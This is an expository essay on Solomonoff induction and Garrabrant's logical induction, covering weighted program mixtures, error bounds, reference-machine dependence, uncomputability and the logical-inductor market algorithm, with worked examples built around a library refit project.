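# Solomonoff induction, Garrabrant induction and what they leave out of agency

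## The claim and the background it needs

Solomonoff induction and Garrabrant induction are two mathematical theories of ideal reasoning under uncertainty. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the early 1960s, is a method for predicting any stream of data that a computer program could generate. Garrabrant induction, also called logical induction, dates from 2016 and is named after the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. It assigns probabilities to mathematical and logical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Researchers use both as reference points when they ask what good reasoning would look like with vast amounts of computing time. Both are theories of belief, and neither includes a step where the reasoner chooses an action.

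### Predicting and acting

An agent does more than hold beliefs. The LessWrong topic page *Agent Foundations* describes intelligent agents as minds that try to make the things they want happen, and calls the study of the basic confusions about them "agent foundations". An ordinary example shows how much this adds to prediction. Ruth runs the refit of a small public library, which must reopen on 1 September. She works with two staff colleagues, a contract electrician, a contract joiner, and volunteers who will move the books.

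Ruth needs to predict some things, such as whether the shelving will arrive by 10 August. A stranger with the supplier's delivery records could predict that as well as she can, and the stranger's own wishes would have no bearing on the answer. To decide whether to hire a second electrician, Ruth needs a list of options, a view of what would follow from each (including those she will reject, whose results nobody will ever observe), and a way of ranking the results, such as a figure for what a week's delay costs. A forecast can help her work out what would follow from each option, but not list the options or rank the results.

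An accurate prediction can still mislead someone who has to make a decision. Suppose that on earlier jobs Ruth hired a second electrician only when the work had already fallen behind. Her records then show that jobs with two electricians finished late, so anyone who hears that she has hired a second electrician should expect a late finish. But this pattern doesn't help Ruth decide whether to hire one, because the extra electrician may have shortened every one of those jobs. She needs to know what her choice would change, and a predictor learns from the records what tends to accompany her choices.

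She also has limited time to decide. She could compare thousands of possible schedules, but that would leave her less time to work on the library. The people around her also form expectations about her. The joiner knows that Ruth pads her deadlines, so he hears "10 August" as "15 August". Ruth knows he does this, so she says "5 August". When she puts a colleague in charge of the electrics, she gives away some authority, and the colleague may use it in ways Ruth would not have chosen.

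Predicting and acting overlap more than these examples suggest. If Ruth announces that the library will open on 1 September, her forecast makes the opening more likely, because the volunteers book time off work. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, goes further and treats action in general as a form of prediction. The researcher Jan Kulveit explains the idea with a cup of tea in episode *32* (2024) of AXRP, a podcast of interviews on AI research. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory inputs. A person who is about to drink believes that the cup will soon be in their hand, and the machinery that predicts the sensation also produces the movement that makes the prediction come true.

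If active inference is right, one mechanism can both predict and act, but that would not make every predictor an agent. Something still has to determine which predictions the body sets out to fulfil, such as having tea or going without, and a system that only forecasts has no component for this. Ruth may think rain on 1 September and the library opening that day are equally probable, but she organises her summer only around the opening.

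### Programs, priors and two kinds of uncertainty

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer can carry out. It can serve as a hypothesis about a stream of symbols. For example, "print 0, then 1, and repeat" is the hypothesis that the symbols alternate between 0 and 1, and the next symbol may refute it. Solomonoff induction uses all programs as hypotheses and gives shorter ones more weight at the start.

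A hypothesis's prior probability is the probability it has before the evidence comes in. Bayesian updating revises it by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the evidence, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that a new supplier is unreliable. Unreliable suppliers miss their first delivery date 60% of the time, and reliable ones miss it 10% of the time. The supplier misses the date. Out of 100 such suppliers, 20 would be unreliable and 12 of those would miss the date, while 80 would be reliable and 8 of those would miss it. Of the 20 that miss the date, 12 are unreliable, so Ruth's probability rises from 20% to 60%.

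In that example, Ruth lacked a fact about the world, and the missed delivery gave her some information about it. Philosophers and computer scientists call this empirical uncertainty. The standard example is a coin that someone has tossed and covered with a hand. Looking at the coin will reveal which side is up, but thinking about it won't.

Logical uncertainty comes from computation that has not been done, rather than from missing facts about the world. Someone who has never looked up the 200,000th decimal digit of pi does not know what it is, even though the definition of pi fixes it. They could compute it, but may reasonably decide that the answer is not worth the effort. Ruth constantly faces this kind of uncertainty. Her spreadsheet lists forty tasks, with the length of each and the tasks that must come before it. These entries determine the earliest possible finishing date, but she is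 uncertain about the date until she or the spreadsheet does the arithmetic. Most of her practical questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. To predict whether the refit will finish on time, for example, she has to judge how the supplier will behave and do sums she has not yet done.

A digit of pi is an easy case, because a known, finite calculation settles it. Whether a given program will ever stop can be much harder to settle, because running the program long enough will show that it stops if it does, but can never prove that it won't.

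Standard probability theory does not handle logical uncertainty well. Its rules require that every logical truth have probability 1 and that whatever follows from a statement be at least as probable as the statement. A reasoner who obeys them and is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore give "the 200,000th digit of pi is 7" a probability of exactly 1 or 0. A person who has not done the calculation would sensibly answer about one in ten, but that breaks the rules. Updating does not solve the problem, because the result of the calculation already followed from what the reasoner believed and so does not count as new evidence.

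Solomonoff induction handles uncertainty like that about the covered coin. Its user does not know which program is producing the data, but the definition takes each program's output as known. Garrabrant induction handles uncertainty like that about the digit of pi. *Market Logic I*, a LessWrong post, describes it as a somewhat plausible sketch of reasoning under computational uncertainty, in which the basic idea is to build a prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price of a contract works as a probability for the event. In Garrabrant's version, the contracts concern logical statements and the traders are programs. If the late digits of pi show no pattern that a fast program could exploit, the price of "this digit is 7" settles near 10%.

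### The remark

The claim comes from a comment in an online discussion about whether an agent's beliefs, goals and actions could all be parts of a single web of beliefs. The commenter thought that Garrabrant induction, although more specific than Solomonoff induction, is still too general to single out the parts of intelligence and agency that people care about and encounter in practice.

The commenter offered a general impression in one sentence, without saying which parts of agency were meant or citing a theorem or experiment. A reader who wants an argument has to assemble one from the wider literature on ideal reasoners, limited computation, and agents that reason about one another. Ruth's situation suggests that the neglected parts would include limited time to think, the choice of actions, dealings with other agents, and delegation.

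The word "narrower" makes better sense as a comparison of internal machinery, since Garrabrant induction is not a special case of Solomonoff induction. Garrabrant induction assigns probabilities to statements, while Solomonoff induction assigns them to continuations of a data stream. The weighted hypotheses in Solomonoff induction affect one another only through their shares of the total weight. Garrabrant induction has traders that respond to prices and, by trading, change the prices that other traders respond to. This is at least a sketch of parts interacting inside a mind, and someone who hopes to understand agency might well find it the more promising of the two. The complaint is that the sketch is still too general.

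### Objections that need different evidence

People who doubt the value of ideal theories of reasoning often fail to distinguish between several complaints. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles facing a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, includes more than one of them. According to the survey, traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, where it can model that environment in every detail and has no need to reason about itself. A real agent's models must fit inside the world they describe. It cannot feed one action after another into its environment and compare the results, because its own deliberation is one of the events in that environment. Its parts can also change and work against each other.

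The demand that models fit inside the world leads to an *objection from resources*, which is that the theory assumes time, memory or knowledge that no agent has. If a theory required Ruth to weigh every possible program that might describe her supplier's behaviour, she could not comply, and neither could anyone else. The evidence for this objection comes from computer science, where there are proofs that no program can carry out the method, or that any program which does so takes impossibly long. A defender can also use computer science to reply, by constructing a method that needs fewer resources and proving that it keeps the property people valued in the ideal one.

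An *objection from omission* holds that nothing in the theory represents the feature in question. Solomonoff induction takes in symbols and outputs probabilities for the next symbol. Nothing in its definition represents an option or a preference, so one cannot express Ruth's question about the second electrician in the theory. To test such an objection, one reads the definitions and tries to express the missing feature using them. A defender can also extend the theory, as the computer scientist Marcus Hutter did with AIXI, an ideal agent that combines a Solomonoff-style predictor with actions and rewards. The survey's point about the environment that is not a function gives reason to doubt that AIXI's way of adding actions suits an agent inside its world, but it does not show that AIXI lacks actions.

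The remark about Garrabrant induction is an *objection from generality*. According to this objection, the theory has room for the feature but leaves open when and why it appears. The phrase "not specific enough" suggests this reading. The surrounding discussion also supports it, because the participants had already agreed that Garrabrant induction is rich enough to contain elaborate dealings among traders that reason about one another, and none of them complained that the market takes too long to run.

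Let S be the set of all systems that satisfy a theory's definition, and let F be some feature, such as stable delegation among a system's parts. The objection from resources is that S contains no system anyone could build or be. The objection from omission is that the theory's vocabulary cannot express F. The generality objection is that some members of S have F while others lack it, and the theory provides no informative condition C such that every member of S that meets C provably has F.

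To support the generality objection, a critic could exhibit two logical inductors, one whose traders form lasting divisions of labour and one whose traders never do. This would show that the definition does not determine whether such divisions form. A defender would have to find the condition C and prove the theorem. Results that bear on the other objections do not affect this one. A faster algorithm for Garrabrant induction would make it more practical but no more informative about delegation, and a proof that the existing algorithm is hopelessly slow would not show that the theory is too general. AIXI adds actions to Solomonoff induction, but its definition gives no account of when a capable agent would divide its work among helpers.

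Showing that a theory leaves something open is also too easy to count as criticism by itself. Newtonian mechanics permits suspension bridges but does not predict where people will build them, and nobody considers this a flaw. The critic therefore needs a further premise, that the feature appears regularly in capable agents and explains enough of their success or failure that a theory of agency should account for it. The remark only hints at this premise in its phrase about what people care about. The premise is partly empirical. If people in Ruth's position who refuse to delegate finish their projects just as well as those who delegate, delegation is a poor candidate for the list. The relevant evidence comes from observing organisations, brains and working software, not from theorems about ideal reasoners. The remark can therefore be challenged in two separate ways, by disputing that the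 theories leave the feature open or by disputing that the feature matters this much to agency.

Garrabrant induction does identify a condition that produces at least one feature, though it is a feature of belief. The framework's prices come to behave approximately like classical probabilities, and *Market Logic I* traces this to the assumption of classical logic. The published version builds in that assumption by letting traders bet on every combination of the market's statements that can be formed with "and", "or" and "not". An earlier draft obtained the same result from special rules for arbitrage, the practice of profiting from inconsistent prices. An equally good explanation of delegation would identify what about a market, or about the problem its traders face, makes some of them hand work to others.

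## How Solomonoff induction makes predictions

The objections from resources, omission and generality all depend on what a theory's definition contains, and Solomonoff induction has a short definition. Its data need only the symbols 0 and 1, since these can encode other records. Ruth could record her supplier's history by writing 0 for each on-time delivery and 1 for each late one. If the record so far is 0101, she wants to know the probability that the next bit is 0.

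### Programs weighted by length

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed four models of prediction and proved little about them. In one, a string's prior probability depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, and a universal one can imitate any other once it has read a description of it. The mathematician Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous around 1970, using what are now called monotone machines, which read their programs and write their output one bit at a time and never erase what they have written.

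Once someone has fixed such a machine, the recipe is simple. Give every program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so that a 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024 and each further bit halves the weight. Keep only the programs whose output begins with the data. Then see how much of the remaining weight belongs to programs that print 0 next, and how much to programs that print 1. If x is the data, M(x) stands for the total weight of the programs that survive:

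M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal if removing its last bit would stop it from printing x. The sum includes only minimal programs because it would otherwise count the same program again with every possible string of useless bits added to the end. The function M is the universal semimeasure. The predicted probability that a 0 follows x is M(x0)/M(x), where x0 means x with a 0 added to the end.

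Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, interpret a program's weight, 2^(−length), as the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. M(x) is therefore the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its program comes from coin tosses. Tossing a coin for each bit of the output itself would produce a thousand zeros with probability 2^(−1,000), but a very short program can print zeros forever, and coin tosses produce that program far more often. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, an online tutorial, builds on this contrast to derive Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, from the assumption that the world has a random description rather than a random history.

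### The same predictions from a mixture

Bayesian updating gives the same predictions if hypotheses can assign probabilities to the next bit instead of predicting it with certainty. Suppose Ruth considers only three hypotheses about her supplier: that he is always on time (all zeros), that he alternates between on time and late, and that each delivery is like a fair coin toss. Their starting weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, and the table shows how they change with each update, without rescaling.

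| Record so far | All zeros | Alternating | Fair coin | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.63 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0.83 |
| 010 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.10 |
| 0101 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0.94 |

The first late delivery eliminates "all zeros". The alternating hypothesis keeps its full weight because it predicted every bit with certainty, while the coin loses half its weight with each delivery. After 0101, the ratio of their weights is 8 to 1. The alternating hypothesis gives the next 0 a probability of 1 and the coin gives it 1/2, so the mixture gives it 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2, which is 17/18, or about 0.94. If the fifth delivery is late, only the coin remains. The full theory would still have other hypotheses, since the initial weights of these three add up to 5/8 and all the others share the rest.

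The coin also shows how programs that each print one fixed output can together form a probabilistic hypothesis. On a universal machine, some short program copies the rest of its input to its output. If that program is 2 bits long, then those 2 bits followed by 0101 make a 6-bit program that prints 0101 and has weight 1/64, the same as the coin's weight in the last row of the table.

For the two forms to match in general, the mixture has to include every *lower semicomputable semimeasure*. A semimeasure is like a probability measure, except that the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x. They do for M because some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more, as Hutter explains in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can produce estimates that never fall and that approach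 the true value, although the estimates don't show how close they are. The lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the functions that monotone machines yield when fed with coin tosses. If the starting weight of each function is the probability that coin tosses spell out a description of it, the mixture equals M exactly. With the more usual weight, 2 to the power of minus the length of the function's shortest description, the mixture and M agree to within a constant factor.

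A mixture of ordinary computable measures would look more natural, but no program can list exactly those measures, because it would have to determine which machines keep printing forever. A program can list all the monotone machines, including those that stop printing, and the mixture over this larger class is itself a member of the class. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), regards the semimeasure as mainly a formal device for getting this result.

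Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs does much to make these predictors reliable. Many other kinds of random input give exactly the same class of predictors as fair coin tosses, although a program's weight then no longer depends simply on its length. He attributes the predictors' reliability to a property called dominance, which they have however they are written down.

### Dominance and the error bound

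One predictor dominates another if its probability for every string is at least a fixed positive fraction of the other's. Let μ be the true source of the data, and let K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the universal machine imitate μ. Then, for every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives a short proof of this. A fraction 2^(−K(μ)) of all coin-toss sequences begin with the program that imitates μ, and on those the machine behaves exactly as μ does. The other sequences can only add to M(x).

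One standard penalty for a forecast is the log loss, which is 1 bit if the forecast gave a probability of 1/2 to what happened, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. M's losses on successive forecasts add up to −log₂ M(x). By dominance, this total exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) bits, however long the data run. In Ruth's example, the alternating hypothesis started with a weight of 1/8, which corresponds to 3 bits, so her mixture loses at most 3 bits in total if the deliveries alternate for ever.

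The best-known result concerns squared errors. At each step, take the difference between the forecast and the true probability that the next bit is 1, and square it. Solomonoff published a bound on the expected total in 1978. Hutter first rescales M's two forecasts at each step so that they add up to 1, which preserves dominance, and then argues as follows:

1. By dominance, the natural logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is at most K(μ) ln 2 for every string x. Its average over the strings that μ generates can be no larger.
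2. The ratio for a whole string is the product of the ratios for its bits, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per bit. The average of each term is a relative entropy, which measures how far the forecast for that bit is from the true probability.
3. If the true probability of a 1 is y and the forecast is z, the relative entropy is at least 2(y − z)².
4. Twice the total expected squared error is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2.

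Dividing by two gives

total expected squared error ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 × K(μ)

Hutter also allows for an additive constant that depends on how μ is encoded. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, about 125 typed characters, the bound is about 347. Rathmanner and Hutter state it as K(μ) ln 2, or about 693, because they sum the squared errors for both symbols instead of one.

A total of 347 is small for an endless stream. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of forecasts off by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700. If the source involves no randomness, the log loss also limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose someone always guesses the bit with the higher forecast. Each wrong guess means the actual bit had a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least 1 bit to the log loss. If a 1,000-bit program generates the stream, they will therefore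 guess wrong at most about 1,000 times.

When the source is noisy, even someone who knows μ keeps making mistakes. Hutter compares two guessers who pick each bit at random according to their forecasts, the first using μ and the second using M. If the first expects to make E errors, the second expects to make at most H + √(2EH) more, where H is about K(μ) ln 2. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe and E is a million, the bound is about 38,000 extra errors, or less than 4%.

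A bound on the total error does not determine when the errors will occur. After n ones in a row, M's probability for a 0 is roughly proportional to 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. This probability is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a shorter program can print 1,000,000. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this may seem absurd, but they see some sense in being cautious at simple numbers. The bound on the total error keeps such peaks in probability few and small.

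### What the guarantee assumes

The squared-error bound applies when the observer's data come from a computable source, meaning a program that may use random numbers. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a very weak assumption, since every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about the world and is hard to evaluate. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) called the assumption a blind spot, because M gives zero probability to any uncomputable sequence, such as a complete list of which programs stop.

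This objection applies less to the log-loss result, because that result holds for each individual string, whatever its source. If Ruth's supplier followed an uncomputable rule, M might predict his deliveries badly, but its total loss would still exceed that of any given computable forecaster by at most a constant.

The observer also has to be passive. The true probability of the next bit may depend on earlier bits but not on the forecast. Suppose Ruth tells the supplier what M predicts, and he does whichever thing M gives a lower probability. The stream then depends on M, which no program can compute, so the source is not computable and the squared-error bound no longer applies. The bound also doesn't cover anything Ruth never observes, such as how a supplier she turned down would have performed.

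### The choice of machine

These figures depend on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. If machine V can imitate machine U using an interpreter c bits long, any hypothesis that takes K bits on U takes at most K + c bits on V. Moving from U to V therefore adds at most c bits to the bound on log loss and about 0.35c to the bound on squared error. An interpreter of 10,000 bits would add about 3,500 to the squared-error bound. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with terrible choices of machine.

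But c can be arbitrarily large, and Young notes that a poor enough choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large too. Suppose Ruth uses a machine V that prints 0101 followed by endless ones whenever its program begins with a 0. If the program begins with twenty 1s, V runs the rest of it as the original machine would, and on any other program it prints nothing. V is still universal, because it can run every program with 20 extra bits. After 0101, "late from now on" has a weight of 1/2, while the weights of Ruth's three hypotheses are about a million times smaller than on the original machine. The probability of another punctual delivery is therefore about one in four million on V, compared with 0.94 on the original machine.

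If the next delivery comes on time, the rogue hypothesis is ruled out, and V's forecasts match the original ones from then on. A more malicious designer could have made the rogue program agree with the data for a million bits before it went wrong. Sterkenburg explains that the order of the choices matters. If someone picks two machines first, the difference in complexity per bit approaches zero as the data get longer. But someone who already has the data can pick a second machine that changes their complexity by "literally anything".

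Defenders disagree about how to respond. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that prior knowledge reduces its effect. *Realism about the external world* (2026) appeals to algorithmic information theory, where theorists prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. That policy is consistent, but a prediction such as "the next delivery will probably be late" does not hold for every universal machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone settle on one reference machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. They could then add interpreters for the languages they prefer. This would keep the constants small, but researchers' agreement on a machine is not evidence that its short programs describe the world.

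In *Algorithmic Probability* (2009), Solomonoff recalls that he long considered the dependence on a reference machine a serious flaw. He came to see it as desirable because choosing the machine lets a statistician include prior knowledge. He accepted that this choice can alter the results considerably when samples are small. On this view, two people who start from different machines can both follow the method correctly and still disagree about Ruth's next delivery. For an agent that acts, the disagreement may never go away, since according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias of a bad machine.

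### Why no program can compute M

A computer can approximate M(x) by running all programs side by side, a few steps of each at a time, and adding a program's weight to a running total once its output begins with x. The total rises towards M(x), but at any stage some short program that hasn't printed x may still be running, and its weight could be large. No general method can tell whether such a program will ever print x, because that method would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this.

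No computable predictor can have this guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument for this in 1963, and Solomonoff gives a version of it. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choosing the less probable bit (or 0 if they are equal). The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern.

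Ruth's mixture of three hypotheses is computable, and it fails to learn a very simple sequence in which each bit is the one the mixture gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The mixture's first forecast gives 0 a probability of 0.8, so the first bit is 1. That eliminates every hypothesis except the fair coin, so every later forecast is a tie and every later bit is 0. The mixture keeps giving each new 0 a probability of 1/2, however many have come before. M learns every computable sequence, including this one. If M were computable, the same rule would produce a computable sequence that M fails to learn, so M cannot be computable.

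M's forecasts are even harder to compute than M. Each forecast is a ratio of two values of M, and when the estimates of both values are rising, the estimate of the ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg shows that no program can produce estimates of the forecasts that only rise towards the right answer. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence by writing 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed 1/2, then writing a 0 and starting again. The sequence would be computable, but M would never learn to predict it. A program can at best produce estimates that eventually converge to the right answer, with no indication of when they are close.

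Exact Solomonoff induction takes an infinite amount of computation, which is a different problem from being slow. Another reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue contrasted it with chess, where searching every line of play would take an absurdly large but finite amount.

Solomonoff counted the method's uncomputability in its favour, because only an uncomputable method can eventually find every regularity. In practice people can use computable approximations, but these aren't guaranteed to find every regularity and may not agree with one another, even in the long run. Sterkenburg concludes instead that there is no universal method of prediction. Such a method would have to learn every computable pattern and also be something a person or machine could carry out, and Putnam's argument shows that no method can meet both requirements. He adds that anyone willing to give up the second requirement could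 use the plain mixture of computable measures, which also learns every computable pattern and whose probabilities add up to 1.

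## How Garrabrant induction assigns probabilities to logical statements

The rules of probability require whatever follows from a statement to be at least as probable as the statement. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of every theorem of arithmetic, however long its proof, as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. Later writers proposed suspending the requirement until someone proves the implication, but that leaves open what probability to assign in the meantime.

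Searching for a proof for a fixed time shows only whether one can be found in that time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents Garrabrant induction as one way to assign something like probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

### From sure losses to unlimited losses

Garrabrant induction adapts an old argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together guarantee that person a loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability by pointing out that anyone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a Dutch book.

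This standard is too strict for anyone who hasn't finished calculating. Suppose Ruth's forty tasks cannot be finished before 3 September, but she has not run the spreadsheet and thinks there is a 50% chance that they will be finished by 31 August. The electrician, who has done the arithmetic, sells her a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if the schedule ends by 31 August. She is certain to lose her 50 cents. A bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the other person doesn't, so only someone who knows every logical fact is safe.

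*Logical Induction* relaxes the standard in two ways. It considers only betting strategies that an efficient program can produce, and it counts a bettor as irrational only if one of those strategies could win an unlimited amount from her while risking a limited amount. Losing 50 cents once no longer makes Ruth irrational, but she would still fail the test if she kept making the same kind of mistake forever and an efficient program could profit from it each time.

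### Statements as shares

The proved statements come from a *deductive process*, a program that outputs a finite set of statements each day and never withdraws any. On day n, the standard example outputs every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers.

Each day the market also sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. We can imagine a market maker who must buy or sell any number of shares at the listed prices.

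A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy sets the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. Traders can sell shares they do not own, receiving the price now and owing $1 if the statement is true. For example, a trader might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sell one of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. Once the deductive process has settled the two arithmetic statements, the trader is 53 cents ahead if the conjecture is true and $1.53 ahead if it is false.

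Garrabrant and his co-authors value such holdings using *plausible worlds*. A plausible world labels every statement true or false, respecting "and", "or" and "not", and labels as true everything the deductive process has output so far. It need not respect deeper consequences, which are hard to work out. For example, "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" can both be true in a plausible world until the deductive process outputs something that rules this out.

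*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) explains that under a simpler rule, where a share pays out only when the deductive process proves the statement, the market would predict which statements have proofs instead of which are true. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader has gained at least $5, even though the deductive process will never prove either statement.

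A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and the proof arrives on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day is never down more than $5, and from day 10 it gains 50 cents a day forever.

The gains only have to be possible, which matters for statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Suppose the price of such a statement sinks towards zero. A trader can buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, and never spend more than $1 altogether. The statement always remains true in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader's wealth has no limit. The price therefore cannot tend to zero, and a similar argument with selling shows that it cannot tend to $1. (A more elaborate trader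 of this sort shows that the limiting prices dominate Solomonoff's M.)

We can now state the *logical induction criterion*:

> A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process.

A trader is "efficiently computable" if it produces its strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomials for mathematical convenience. With a stricter limit on traders, the market would learn fewer patterns but take less time to run.

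Suppose a share in a statement costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 50. Exactly one of the two statements is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth $1, and a trader who buys both for 80 cents is sure to make 20 cents. A logical inductor's prices cannot stay like this, because a trader could then make the same profit every day at no risk.

A trader can also buy in proportion to the gap between the pair's total price and $1. When the gap is 20 cents, it buys 0.2 of a pair and gains 4 cents. In general, its gain in dollars is the square of the gap. In a logical inductor, the squares of the daily gaps must therefore add up to a finite total, so a gap of 10 cents or more can occur on only finitely many days, although the criterion does not limit how many.

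### How the market finds a price

The criterion rules out some markets, but it is not obvious that any market satisfies it, because the prices have to withstand trades that themselves depend on the prices. A case with one statement and two traders shows how this can work. At price p, one trader wants to buy 2(0.8 − p) shares and the other wants to buy 0.2 − p, where a negative number means selling.

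| Price p | Demand of 2(0.8 − p) | Demand of 0.2 − p | Net demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | buys 1.2 | none | +1.2 |
| 0.50 | buys 0.6 | sells 0.3 | +0.3 |
| 0.60 | buys 0.4 | sells 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.80 | none | sells 0.6 | −0.6 |

Net demand is 1.8 − 3p, which is zero when p is 0.6. This price is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2, with twice as much weight on 0.8 because the 0.8 trader responds twice as strongly to the price. At 60 cents one trader buys exactly what the other sells, so the market maker takes no risk. If the statement is true, the seller loses 16 cents to the buyer, and if it is false, the buyer loses 24 cents to the seller.

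Continuity ensures that such a price exists. If net demand is positive at a low price and negative at a high one, and it changes without jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between. Suppose instead that a trader bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or above. Its demand would jump from +1 to −1, and if it were alone in the market, no price would bring net demand to zero.

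With many statements, a trader's demand for one can depend on the prices of all the others. Prices for k statements form a point in a k-dimensional cube with sides running from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous rule that maps this cube into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Garrabrant and his co-authors apply the theorem to a rule that adds to each price the net demand for that statement, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0.

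If this rule leaves a price unchanged, then either net demand is zero, the traders want to buy at $1, or they want to sell at $0. Nobody can profit by paying $1 for a share that is worth at most $1, or by giving a share away. So at a fixed point, the combined trades make no money in any world.

Applying the rule repeatedly does not reliably find the fixed point. In the two-trader example, starting from 0.5, it produces 0.8, 0.2 and 1, then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The sequence stays at 0.6 only if it starts there, so the algorithm has to search for the fixed point another way.

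### The algorithm

The construction combines all efficiently computable traders into one and chooses prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing.

1. *List the traders.* No general test shows whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. Each day, the algorithm runs each program it has reached for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program does not produce a valid strategy in time, it makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere in this list.

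2. *Cap the losses.* For each trader, the algorithm makes one copy that can lose at most $1, another that can lose at most $2, and so on. It shrinks the first trade that could take a copy past its cap in some plausible world, and cancels all that copy's later trades.

3. *Add the traders together.* The copy of trader k with a cap of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b). Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many traders take part on any day. The weighted caps add up to $2, which is the most the combined trader can lose.

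4. *Set the prices.* The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever statements are true. Exact prices with no gain exist by Brouwer's theorem. By continuity, fractions close enough to them keep the gain below the limit, so the search always ends.

The combined trader can never gain more than $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploited this market. Its losses would have a limit, so one of its copies would have a loss cap too high to ever restrict its trades. That copy has a fixed positive weight, and the rest of the combined trader can lose at most $2. The combined trader's possible gains would then have no limit either, contradicting the $1 limit. The prices therefore form a logical inductor.

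The deductive process affects this algorithm only through the caps. Suppose a copy with a cap of $1 buys two shares of a statement for 40 cents each. Until the statement is settled, the copy can risk only another 20 cents, because the shares may be worthless. If the deductive process proves the statement, the shares are worth $2 in every plausible world and the copy can risk $2.20. If the deductive process refutes the statement, the copy still has only 20 cents to risk. Traders that predict well can therefore place larger bets later, which gives them more influence on prices.

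Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a simpler version that cancels a trade completely if the trader cannot afford it. They say the change makes no difference, but demand then jumps when a price change makes a trade unaffordable, and Brouwer's theorem applies only if demand is continuous. The original algorithm avoids the jump by shrinking the trade gradually as the price changes.

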